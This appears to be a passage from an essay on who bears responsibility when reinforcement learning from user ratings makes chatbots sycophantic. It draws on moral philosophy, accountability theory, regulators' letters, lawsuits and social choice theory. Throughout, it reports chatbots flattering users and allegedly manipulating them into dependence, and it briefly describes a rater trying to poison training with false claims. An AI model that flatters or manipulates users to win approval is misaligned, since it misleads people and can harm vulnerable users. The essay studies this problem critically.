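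Philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied to Budolfson in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) that if the slack in a system is large enough to make one person's restraint pointless, it may also make the restraint of everyone likely to cooperate pointless. The same advice then applies to individuals and the group, so there is no paradox. In the last row of the table, about 10,000 voters would have to switch to stop the launch. If only 5,000 would ever consider switching, they have no reason, individually or together, to do so in order to stop the launch.

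The excuse that one rating makes no difference is usually stronger for launch decisions than for training, because almost every rating relevant to a question affects training slightly, while a single rating usually doesn't change a launch decision. However, the same rating may be used for both.

### Whether a negligible contribution can be wrong

Some philosophers accept the excuse. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car for fun on a sunny Sunday afternoon. He argues that climate change would be just as bad if he stayed at home. He considers a series of moral principles that might forbid the drive and concludes that no defensible one does. He still grants that it is morally better not to waste fuel and that people who save it deserve praise. He also thinks that governments have a duty to act, because their actions do make a difference.

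If this holds for a drive, it seems to hold even more clearly for a thumbs-up, which takes a second and reports an opinion the company asked for. But the argument depends on the claim that the outcome would be just as bad without the act. That claim is strong for most launches but weaker for training, where the rating may change a few real conversations. Someone who uses this excuse for training has to argue that changing seven answers in a million is too little to matter.

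Nefsky tries to show that an act can help even if it makes no difference. Her example is voting in a large election. Many voters don't believe they will cast the deciding vote but still think that voting helps elect their candidate, and she argues that they are right.

It is hard to say what helping means if it isn't making a difference. Fanciullo sets out her answer in *What Is the Point of Helping*. An act helps to bring about an outcome if it can be part of the cause and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen for lack of enough such acts. Putting money into a parking meter already paid up to the end of charging hours doesn't help prevent a ticket, even if the time on the meter is what stops the police from writing one, because there was never any risk of a ticket for lack of money.

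By this test, a programmer who explains why a chatbot's code is insecure helps make the chatbot safer if the flaw might otherwise remain because too few people report it. The programmer doesn't help if the company has already fixed the flaw or never uses such reports. Being able to help is a reason to give good feedback, but it isn't enough to make someone who clicks carelessly blameworthy.

Fanciullo objects with a variation on the water cart. Instead of 9,999 other people who may each add a pint, there are 9,999 machines that may each release one, with the same probabilities. If only people's acts count, Nefsky's test gives a person reason to add water in the first case but not in the second, although the pint does the same thing in both. Fanciullo finds this implausible and doubts that the possibility of helping is a reason at all. The objection applies to ratings because companies combine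 people's reactions with scores from AI judges. It would be odd if a correction became pointless because software had supplied most of the others. Nefsky could count the machines' contributions too, but Fanciullo argues that people would then have reason to add their pint even if one machine held all the remaining water and would release either all of it or none.

Nefsky's view of how much people owe is easier to apply. She compares Ms. Lavish, who flies often and takes her SUV for a pleasure drive most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. A single trip by either can produce the same emissions and pleasure, so if trips are judged by expected harm, either both are wrong or neither is. Nefsky thinks both results are mistaken, and concludes that people have a duty to keep their emissions low enough over time, not to avoid each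 trip.

Under a similar duty, people who rate answers every day would have to be careful often enough, but someone who occasionally picks a pleasing answer would not violate it. This fits the evidence that frequent raters have more influence. How much carelessness is too much remains open, as it does in Nefsky's discussion of emissions.

### Responsibility without a group

If single raters do too little to deserve blame, perhaps the blame belongs to all of them together. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even strangers can be responsible as a group. In her example, passengers in a subway car who watch one person attack another, and could stop the attack together at little risk, are responsible for doing nothing because any reasonable person could see what to do. When it is less obvious what to do, strangers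 may instead be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide.

Raters don't meet the first condition. Unlike the passengers, who see the attack and one another, raters see a single answer and a button. Many would also disagree about whether a more reassuring chatbot is harmful. Held's second condition is more demanding, because users could in principle organise, but feedback buttons give them no way to find one another. A programming forum or a patients' association has less of an excuse once it knows of a problem, because its members already talk to each other.

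In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set stricter conditions for holding a group responsible. They count a group as an agent in its own right if it is organised to form judgements and goals and to act on them consistently. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and can control which one it takes. The users of a chatbot have no shared judgement or goal, and no procedure for reaching one. The procedure that combines their ratings belongs to the company. The company is a group agent, but its duties are a separate question.

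The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered an alternative to blame. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she considered people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. They have usually broken no rule and intended no harm, so it makes little sense to treat them like someone who has injured a neighbour. But their purchases help keep the system going. Under Young's "social connection model", everyone who contributes to an injustice in this way has a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility concerns future action and does not imply guilt. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together.

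Applied to feedback, the model gives most users little responsibility, because they have almost no power over the reward signals and gain only a free or cheap service. It gives more to those who can act together, such as an employer with thousands of accounts or an organisation that represents patients. People who suffer under the present system also share the responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in change and know what is wrong. Users who prefer candour would therefore have some reason to report flattery instead of ignoring the feedback buttons. The users who publicly mocked GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 did something similar, whether or not they saw it as a duty.

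In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum questioned the separation of responsibility from blame. She argued that people who have a responsibility to act and do nothing year after year seem to be at fault. Her objection is hard to answer when people know what to do and have the means to do it. It has less force for ordinary users, because it is often unclear what they could do to affect a company's training.

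Young's model also fits ratings imperfectly because it addresses structural injustice, which exposes some people to domination or deprivation while others gain. A chatbot that uses too many emoji does not create such an injustice, but one that encourages vulnerable people in harmful habits may well do so.

### Four people who rate answers

Philosophers generally blame people for a bad outcome only if they knew, or could reasonably have known, what they were doing, had control over it, and had a reasonable alternative. A person can therefore be blameless for an act that leaves people worse off. These conditions give different results for four kinds of rater.

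The first person likes flattery. After a quarrel with a friend, she asks a chatbot who was right, is told that she was, and taps the thumbs-up. She controls the click but knows little about its consequences. Knowing more about chatbots might not help her recognise the flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that it worked just as well on people who knew that an AI had written it. The company asked whether she liked the answer, and she answered truthfully. It would be unreasonable to require her to stay silent or give a false answer. She is not to blame for the rating, though she may be to blame for not apologising to her friend.

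The second rater is careless. He approves a piece of code because it looks professional, without running it. He could easily have left it unrated. Benhammou (2025), in *Beyond the prompt*, argues that users share responsibility for how models develop and that they can control their "acceptance through ignorance", which means relying on a system without understanding it. This describes his fault fairly well, but Benhammou also notes that many users don't know they influence models.

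He also can't know whether many other users share his bias towards code that looks professional, so he can't count on their ratings to correct his. He is mildly to blame for one click and more to blame if he rates this way all day, as Nefsky's view of emissions suggests.

The third user knows that ratings train the model and gives flattering answers a thumbs-up anyway. She knows more than the first user but probably still less than Parfit's torturers, who know that their victims suffer and that enough of the others will press their buttons. To match them, she would also need to know that many people reward flattery, that the company gives their reactions weight, and that the result does more harm than good. She could have learned some of this from news coverage of GPT-4o, but whether the harm outweighs the good is harder to know. In the earlier example, where an 80% majority liked flattery,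 that depended on whether the minority's loss per person was more than four times the majority's gain per person.

If she does know all this, the theories no longer agree. Her rating is wrong on Parfit's account, and also on Kagan's if the expected harm outweighs any benefit. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument implies that she has no obligation to stop, and Nefsky's implies that she acts wrongly only if she does it too often. She could withhold the rating or add a comment with almost no effort, so the excuse that she had no reasonable alternative is weak. But the harm that one rating can be expected to do is small, and even the strictest of these views supports blaming her only for that share, not for the chatbot as a whole.

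The fourth person rates in bad faith. He praises every answer that contains a false claim about a competitor's product, hoping that the chatbot will repeat it. He intends the harm and could stop. He may also have a better chance of success than the others, because a few hundred ratings can matter on a topic that few people rate. Even if the company filters out all his ratings, he is to blame for the attempt. If he recruits others, they share a plan and can no longer say that they merely happened to act alike.

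Sinnott-Armstrong's argument doesn't excuse him, because it concerns people who drive for pleasure, not to cause damage. Young's model doesn't either, since it still assigns ordinary blame to identifiable wrongdoers. On all of these theories, he is at fault, the first user is not to blame, and no honest rater is responsible for the whole result. On all of them, a careful correction is also worth giving if it takes little effort and the company might use it. Sinnott-Armstrong would call it better but not required, while Kagan would value it for its small chance of improving someone's answer. The theories differ on whether a well-informed person who keeps rewarding flattery does something slightly wrong or nothing wrong.

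## Which raters, users and companies can be held to account

Someone may owe an explanation to the people a chatbot harms, even if honest raters are not to blame for how it turns out. A person or organisation is answerable for an outcome if they have to explain it and put it right, whether or not they are to blame. A hospital, for instance, is answerable for an infection on its wards even if no nurse did anything wrong.

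### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard to find one who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

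*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends her earlier argument to machine learning. It describes a process in which one group defines the task and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, and others train many versions, keep the best-scoring one and monitor it after release. Some of these groups build on models from other companies. A bias can enter with the data and grow at a later stage, so it is hard to say whose work caused the harm. The paper still treats tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

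User feedback adds millions of people to this process. Nissenbaum observed that blame is hard to place when the most visible cause of a mishap is separate from the decisions that led to it. GPT-4o's flattery fits this description well. The most visible cause was that users liked it, but OpenAI's staff chose to reward thumbs-up ratings, decided how much to reward them, and chose to release the resulting model.

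In a footnote, Cooper and colleagues warn that when end users help design a system that later harms them, others can shift the blame to those users. They were writing about participatory design, in which people know they are taking part. Someone who taps a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button has much less say, so blaming them for the result would be even less fair.

Cooper and colleagues point out that an error once excused as an unavoidable bug may count as negligence when better tests exist. Sycophancy is probably such an error. A company that released a flattering model today without testing for flattery could hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

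Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability to decide who is answerable. He defines it as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose penalties. The party that has to explain need not have caused the harm directly. It may have the money to compensate people, the knowledge to explain what happened, or a senior position in the organisation. Users have none of these, because a user can explain why she liked an answer but can't explain why the chatbot flatters strangers, or change it.

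### What a paid rater is hired to do

Paid raters seem easier to hold to account, because a company hires them, instructs them and checks their work. But whether a rating is bad depends on what the rater was supposed to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles:

- **Extension.** Raters judge answers as the designers would if they had time to read them all. If the designers disagree with a rating, they can simply overrule it.
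- **Evidence.** Raters report something the designers don't already know, such as whether a statement is true or whether people in their community find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore such reports are being irrational.
- **Authority.** Raters decide a question on behalf of the public, like a small legislature. Their decision counts because of who they are, so they must be a random or representative group, and the company must have agreed to let them decide.

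Coyne argues that under the extension model developers keep all the responsibility. The other two models spread some of it, because they give developers a reason not to interfere with raters' judgments. He says less about what the raters themselves should answer for. The last two columns of this table are an inference from the three roles, not part of his account:

| Role | The rater answers for | The company answers for |
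|---|---|---|
| Extension | Applying the guidelines carefully | The guidelines and the judgments that follow from them |
| Evidence | Being honest and careful, and admitting ignorance | Choosing competent raters and checking what they report |
| Authority | Deciding in good faith, and giving reasons to the people represented | Selecting the group fairly, asking a suitable question and respecting the result |

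Suppose a rater approves an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. If the guidelines required raters to reward a confident tone and ignore accuracy, whoever wrote the guidelines is at fault. If the company wanted evidence about accuracy, the rater should have admitted they didn't know, but the company should not have given a medical question to someone without medical knowledge. The authority model doesn't suit this question, because voting can't make a dose safe. Coyne would also use the evidence model for doses. He reserves authority for matters such as political controversies, and extension mainly for tone, since companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound.

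Companies have given raters different roles. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, stated openly that the researchers were "aligning to our preferences", which is the extension model. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence. Many projects never make the role clear. OpenAI asked its raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne notes, this leaves open whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own views, so a rater who guesses wrong has not done the job badly.

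Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering". A company may claim that independent experts or representatives of the public shaped its chatbot, while it selects raters who agree with its staff and overrules the rest. The raters then appear responsible, although the company has kept control.

### Why none of the three roles fits an end user

A person using a chatbot for their own purposes has no guidelines and usually doesn't know what the designers want, so the extension model fails. The authority model also fails, because users who click feedback buttons are not a representative sample and nobody has told them that they are deciding anything for others.

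User feedback is closest to evidence, but only of something narrow. A thumbs-up on a medical answer shows that the user liked it, perhaps for its tone, length or apparent accuracy. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, whereas a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down combines them all. The user owes at most an honest answer to the feedback question. Someone who merely continues a conversation has not been asked a question, so their next message cannot be an honest or dishonest answer. If the company treats that message as approval, the company is responsible for that interpretation.

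Responsibility is harder to assign in an A/B test. The randomly chosen users resemble Coyne's small legislature because they can determine which chatbot everyone gets. In April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to users' favourable reactions than to its own testers' doubts. But the users did not know that they were voting, and OpenAI had not agreed to be bound by the result. It treated their reactions as evidence and could have rejected them. Saying afterwards that users had chosen the model would have been a form of responsibility laundering, because OpenAI made the decision.

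### How companies check paid raters

One of the two main checks companies use is to mix in gold-standard questions, which the designers have already answered, and count how often each rater's answer matches theirs. OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off when it selected raters for InstructGPT. It also scored applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts. Anthropic did not filter its raters by agreement in the 2022 project and banned only a few for very poor work.

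The other check compares raters with one another. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if their choices were unrelated. If they agree on 75% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.5. A company may retrain or remove raters whose agreement is too low.

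These checks catch people who click at random, but they also wrongly fail some other raters. A rater who agrees with the designers 80% of the time would, by chance, score below 75% on a 20-question test about one time in five. Longer tests reduce this error, but they don't help a careful rater who has a different view from the designers.

Suppose a company tests its raters on 70 clear questions and 30 on which reasonable people disagree, and keeps those who match the test designers' answers at least 75% of the time. A careful rater with minority views who matches 95% of the clear answers but only 20% of the disputed ones scores 72.5% and is dropped. A careless rater who matches 78% of both kinds is kept.

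Losing such raters changes what the chatbot learns. If 60 raters prefer a flattering answer and 40 a candid one, and the checks remove half of the 40, the flattering answer's lead under the Bradley–Terry formula grows from about 0.4 to 1.1, even though no rater's preference has changed.

Coyne thinks agreement scores are reasonable when raters are copying the designers or reporting facts, but make no sense when raters are supposed to reflect a divided public, because disagreement is then part of the information. Removing disagreement may not help much even where there is a right answer, as Meta's comparison of unanimous and single-rater judgments suggested.

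### Pay, guidelines and privacy

Raters have strong reasons to hide disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling published between 2020 and 2025, reports that workers in poorer countries suppress their own views and try to guess "what the requester wants" because they fear not being paid. Payment per task also rewards quick, generic answers. For specialised material, unpaid volunteers were often more accurate than paid workers.

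This evidence covers labelling of all kinds, including images and hate speech, and the review doesn't measure how common each practice is among people who rate chatbots. But the incentive should work the same way wherever a company can withhold pay for disagreement. Such a company may think it is learning what people believe, while its raters are trying to give the answers its designers would give. In that case, the company should answer for the ratings as it would under the extension model, whatever instructions it gives the raters.

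Raters can also object that they did not write the guidelines. This is a good defence if the guidelines required the rating, but a weak one if the rater ignored them. Companies often can't tell later which happened. Munir and colleagues found that projects seldom document the small decisions workers make, such as how to label a borderline case. Without such notes, a manager who finds a bad rating may not know whether to correct the rater or change the guidelines.

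The increasing use of AI in rating makes responsibility harder to assign. Workers now often check a model's proposed labels instead of producing their own, and Munir and colleagues report that they tend to accept a plausible suggestion. Disagreeing takes more effort. If a wrong suggestion gets through, the worker's name is on the record, though the error came from the model and the company designed a task that made it easy to miss.

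Holding individuals to account also requires a record of who gave each rating. Such records can be used to protect minorities as well as to punish them, since some researchers use raters' identities to model how different groups judge the same answer. Monitoring can go much further, and Munir and colleagues cite projects that tracked workers' faces or brainwaves.

For end users, the loss of privacy is greater because a rating may come with an entire private conversation. Removing the user's identity before training, as Anthropic does, protects the user but makes a bad rating harder to trace. If a company replaced names with random codes, it could notice that one account had praised the same false claim hundreds of times and discard those ratings without knowing whose they were, though the conversations might still reveal the user's identity. There seems to be little reason to trace users'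 honest mistakes, because correcting the training does more good than finding the person.

### The case for holding the company answerable

A chatbot's users do not meet List and Pettit's conditions for holding a group responsible, but the company does, because it chooses which feedback signals to use, decides how much each one counts and approves the model's release. The company is also the only party that can withdraw it.

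OpenAI accepted much of this in its 2 May 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, where it wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". The account also shows that the company had some warning. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published standard for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers were studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the checks before release did not yet include their work.

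OpenAI said that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It seems to have foreseen flattery better than the harm it could do. That may reduce the company's blame, but it doesn't affect whether the company has to explain the outcome and put it right.

OpenAI's admission also covers only part of what it was responsible for. The company describes its mistake as misreading the feedback, but it also designed the buttons and decided to turn the clicks into a reward. Even a correctly interpreted thumbs-up becomes harmful if training gives it too much weight.

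### The case that companies serve what users want

The main argument on the other side is that adults can decide for themselves what kind of assistant they like. If most of them prefer a warm one, a company that gives them a cold one is putting its engineers' taste above theirs. OpenAI hints at this argument in the sentence containing its admission, which begins "We build these models for our users". Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". Coyne, too, warns that leaving judgments to designers risks elitism and paternalism.

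Users' preference for flattering answers is a good reason to let them choose a tone, but a much weaker reason to excuse the company from responsibility for the result. A brewery makes what its customers want and is still responsible for a contaminated batch. Flattery can also affect people who never used the chatbot, such as a friend to whom a user owes an apology. And a user who liked one flattering answer has not asked for a chatbot that flatters everybody.

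"What users want" also depends on how a company measures it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, return visits and written complaints can conflict, as they did in April 2025, and the company decides which to rely on. It can't justify that decision by saying it was only following its users.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that talk of users' personal responsibility draws attention away from companies and governments. They compare it to the focus on individual lifestyles in debates about climate change. They say studies have found that one kind of explanation, individual or institutional, tends to crowd out the other. They don't excuse people who misuse AI, and their essay is more about how people use chatbots than how they rate them. But the worry also applies to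 ratings, since a campaign urging users to click more thoughtfully would cost a company little and leave its reward weights unchanged.

### What regulators have demanded

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other chatbot companies, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The Attorneys General (2025) named RLHF as a cause of sycophancy and warned that giving it too much influence could make a model more sycophantic, for example by rewarding short-term feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They based this on OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update.

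The letter listed state laws that the companies might be breaking, including duties to warn users of risks and to avoid marketing defective products. It asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to a long list of changes. Several of these address the problem of many hands directly:

- Companies should name executives who are responsible for sycophantic outputs and product releases.
- They should tie employees' and leaders' performance measures to safety, not only to growth or revenue.
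- They should keep decisions about safety separate from efforts to increase revenue.
- They should train everyone who provides RLHF feedback in the company's policies on sycophancy.

The last demand makes sense for paid raters working under the extension model. Taken literally, it would also cover every user whose thumbs-up enters training, which is hardly practical. Naming an executive is more promising because it gives regulators and the public someone to question before they work out which engineer caused the problem.

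A letter can't prove that anyone broke the law, but investigations and lawsuits followed. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). Florida sued the company the same month. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits.

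*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge in those eight suits as deception, because OpenAI allegedly presented a harmful product as safe. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations.

### The lawsuits over sycophantic design

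The best-known private suit is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn. Under strict liability, they would have to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI's defence cited "misuse" of ChatGPT and limits on the company's liability. The misuse argument places responsibility on the person who was harmed, much as Cooper and colleagues feared, though it concerns his use of the chatbot rather than any rating.

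Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal, so that signal cannot have contributed to his death. OpenAI may have trained earlier versions on other user feedback, such as choices between pairs of answers, but a court would need evidence about the version he used.

In February 2026 a California judge coordinated the *Raine* case with similar suits, in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review counts twelve cases and reports that the plaintiffs criticise the chatbot's "sycophantic design" and say that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety tests. Coordination lets one court handle the questions the cases share, without implying that it accepts the plaintiffs' claims.

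Other rulings have been equally limited. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed in May 2025. It left open whether a chatbot is a "product", and the parties settled before the court decided whether the claims were justified, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. In April 2026 another federal judge refused to dismiss a family's suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide. OpenAI had argued for dismissal because the family was already suing in a state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

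None of these rulings decides whether training on users' approval is a design defect. The attorneys general came closest to calling it one. In their letter, they blamed thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for sycophancy and mentioned defective products, but they said only that they were concerned about possible violations.

Plaintiffs seeking such a ruling face a technical difficulty. Lawyers often show that a design is defective by pointing to a safer one the maker could have used. AI developers may reply that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, as the National Law Review notes. However, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts as asking whether a specific feature works like a part of an ordinary product, without first deciding whether all software is a product. The weight on a reward signal could be such a feature. Engineers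 set it deliberately, and Meta's experiment with hearts shows that a company can build chatbots that differ only in that weight and compare them.

Proving that the feature harmed a particular person would be harder. Civil courts generally require proof that something more likely than not caused the harm. In Meta's experiment, safety violations on test prompts were about 12% more common with the lower weight on hearts than with none. If the hearts prevented no violations, they caused about one in nine of those at the lower weight, so a person harmed by one of these answers could not show that the hearts probably caused it. About three quarters of the goodbyes at the higher weight were due to the hearts, which would easily meet the standard, but a misplaced goodbye seldom gives anyone a reason to sue.

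A state that sues for deception can avoid part of this problem, because its case depends mainly on what the company told the public about safety. Private plaintiffs may learn a great deal even if they lose. Chambers notes that courts can require companies to hand over records of design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments well before a trial. For OpenAI, such records could include the weight it gave to thumbs data and the results of the A/B test, neither of which it has published.

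## Weighting and combining ratings differently

A company that trains on everyone's ratings together has decided how to settle disagreements between raters, even if nobody there thinks of it as a decision. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many people's feedback into one model's behaviour, whether or not anyone has stated it. Scholars have compared such rules since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections. The field is now called social choice theory, and its results also apply to RLHF.

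### Pooled training as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score used in some elections. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last, and the candidate with the most points wins. For chatbot answers, the Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to an alternative. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, pairs of answers drawn evenly, and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score.

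Suppose people ask a chatbot who was right in a quarrel, and it can give a flattering, a tactful or a blunt answer. Of the raters, 60% like the flattering answer best, then the tactful one, then the blunt one. The other 40% like the tactful answer best, then the blunt one, then the flattering one. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives these scores:

| Answer | Beats flattering | Beats tactful | Beats blunt | Average | Fitted score |
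|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Tactful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The tactful answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the flattering one to it. According to the fitted scores, only 42% would. If the company had never shown raters the blunt answer, the flattering one would have won. The winner therefore depends on which answers the company chooses to compare, including whether it shows the blunt one, which nobody likes best.

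Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) focuses on two. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking matches the majority's preference on every pair of answers, the reward model produces that ranking. In the quarrel example, that ranking puts the flattering answer first, then the tactful one, then the blunt one, but pooled training puts the tactful answer first.

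*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that pooled training can violate majority consistency even when raters compare every pair equally often. It can also violate Pareto optimality when the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, because the same weights must fit every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result implies that this second failure disappears if each answer can have its own score. Real reward models fall between these two cases.

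*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem by writing the axioms as linear inequalities. Any reward function that solves them satisfies both axioms. Such a function also gives the top score to an answer that a majority prefers over each alternative. In the quarrel example, that is the flattering answer, which 40% of raters like least. The Borda count instead favoured an answer that everyone ranked first or second, so violating a majority axiom is not always a fault.

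### How much welfare pooling can lose

The axioms concern the order of the answers and ignore how much anyone gains or loses. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) used a ratio called distortion to measure lost benefit. Distortion is the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit people actually get, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost.

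They give each answer a value between 0 and 1 for each person. A person prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability $\sigma(s(u(x)-u(y)))$, where *u* is the value and *s* is how reliably people pick what is better for them. (The paper writes β for *s*.) At *s* = 5, someone who gets full value from one answer and none from the other picks the better one 99% of the time. If each person gives only one rating, no method can guarantee a distortion below

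$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At *s* = 5 this is about 2.5.

An example based on their proof shows why. Suppose one answer, A, is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest, while every other answer is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the 20%. A has an average value of 0.20, and the others have 0.08. When raters compare A with any other answer, nearly all of the 20% pick A, and so do 38% of the 80%, which adds up to half of all raters. The company sees a tie between every pair of answers, and asking more people won't help it identify A, whose average value is two and a half times as high. If it could link several ratings to each person, it might notice that a fifth of its users repeatedly choose A. Removing that link protects privacy but can also hide a strongly affected minority.

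Pooled training can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. If the chatbot can drift freely from its starting point, the distortion is at most the square of the formula, or about 6.4 at *s* = 5. If drift is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with *s*. This happens when raters mostly compared answers with a popular answer that the chatbot almost never gives and cannot learn to give within the limit. The reward model then ranks the available answers by how well they did against the unavailable one, which is a poor guide to which of them serves people better.

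Gölz and colleagues found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum exactly, with or without a limit on drift. It treats training as a game between two chatbots, won by the one whose answers people prefer. The goal is a chatbot that no permitted rival beats on average. The finding is a guarantee about the worst case, and the method can still choose badly for a particular population.

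### Five rules for the same population

The choice of rule matters a great deal in the earlier example, where flattery is mildly better for 80% of people and seriously harms the other 20%. The table gives the result of five rules, with welfare again measured relative to a coin flip between the flattering and the candid answer:

| Rule | Share of flattering answers | Each majority member | Each minority member | Average |
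|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 51% | +0.004 | −0.02 | −0.001 |
| Majority vote | 100% | +0.25 | −1.50 | −0.10 |
| Random dictatorship | 80% | +0.15 | −0.90 | −0.06 |
| Protecting the worst-off | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum total welfare | 0% | −0.25 | +1.50 | +0.10 |

Pooled training needs only the ratings, without names. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it affects everyone's welfare exactly as if the chatbot drew a rater at random for each query and copied that person's choice, including any hesitation. People in the majority pick flattery only 62% of the time, so the result is close to even. (Strong optimisation would push it much higher, as before.)

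A majority vote gives each person one vote, so the company has to know which answer each person prefers overall. Counting ratings instead can give a different result. If the minority made up 22% of people instead of 20%, most ratings would favour candour, although 78% of people would still lean towards flattery. In the original example, flattery wins both counts, and Nash learning without a limit on drift would also produce flattery every time.

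Random dictatorship is a rule that picks one person at random for each query and gives the answer that person prefers. It requires the same information as a majority vote, and the company must fix each person's chance of being picked before anyone rates. The company doesn't have to hold an actual lottery. If people who prefer flattery have an 80% chance of being picked, a single chatbot that flatters 80% of the time has the same average effect.

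The max-min rule picks the chatbot that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. To apply it, the company has to measure everyone's welfare on one scale, from a common baseline. Here any departure from a coin flip makes somebody worse off, so the rule picks the coin flip even if only one person in a million prefers candour. The rule is less rigid when there are many different questions, because someone who loses on one can gain on another.

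Maximising total welfare requires the most knowledge, because the company must know the size of every gain and loss. It is also the most sensitive to mistakes. If the minority's preference strength were −1.9 instead of −3, this rule would switch from never flattering to always flattering, while pooled training would go from flattering 51% of the time to 52%.

Most people give too few ratings for a company to know their preferences well. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of predicting which tweets individual raters would find offensive. A model trained on majority labels scored 66.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100. A model with a separate component for each rater scored 61.9, which the researchers attribute to raters who had labelled few tweets. A third model, which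 learned a short numerical profile of each rater and shared everything else across raters, scored 69.7. A chatbot company could use such profiles to estimate what individuals want before combining their views, though the study tested only the classification of short texts.

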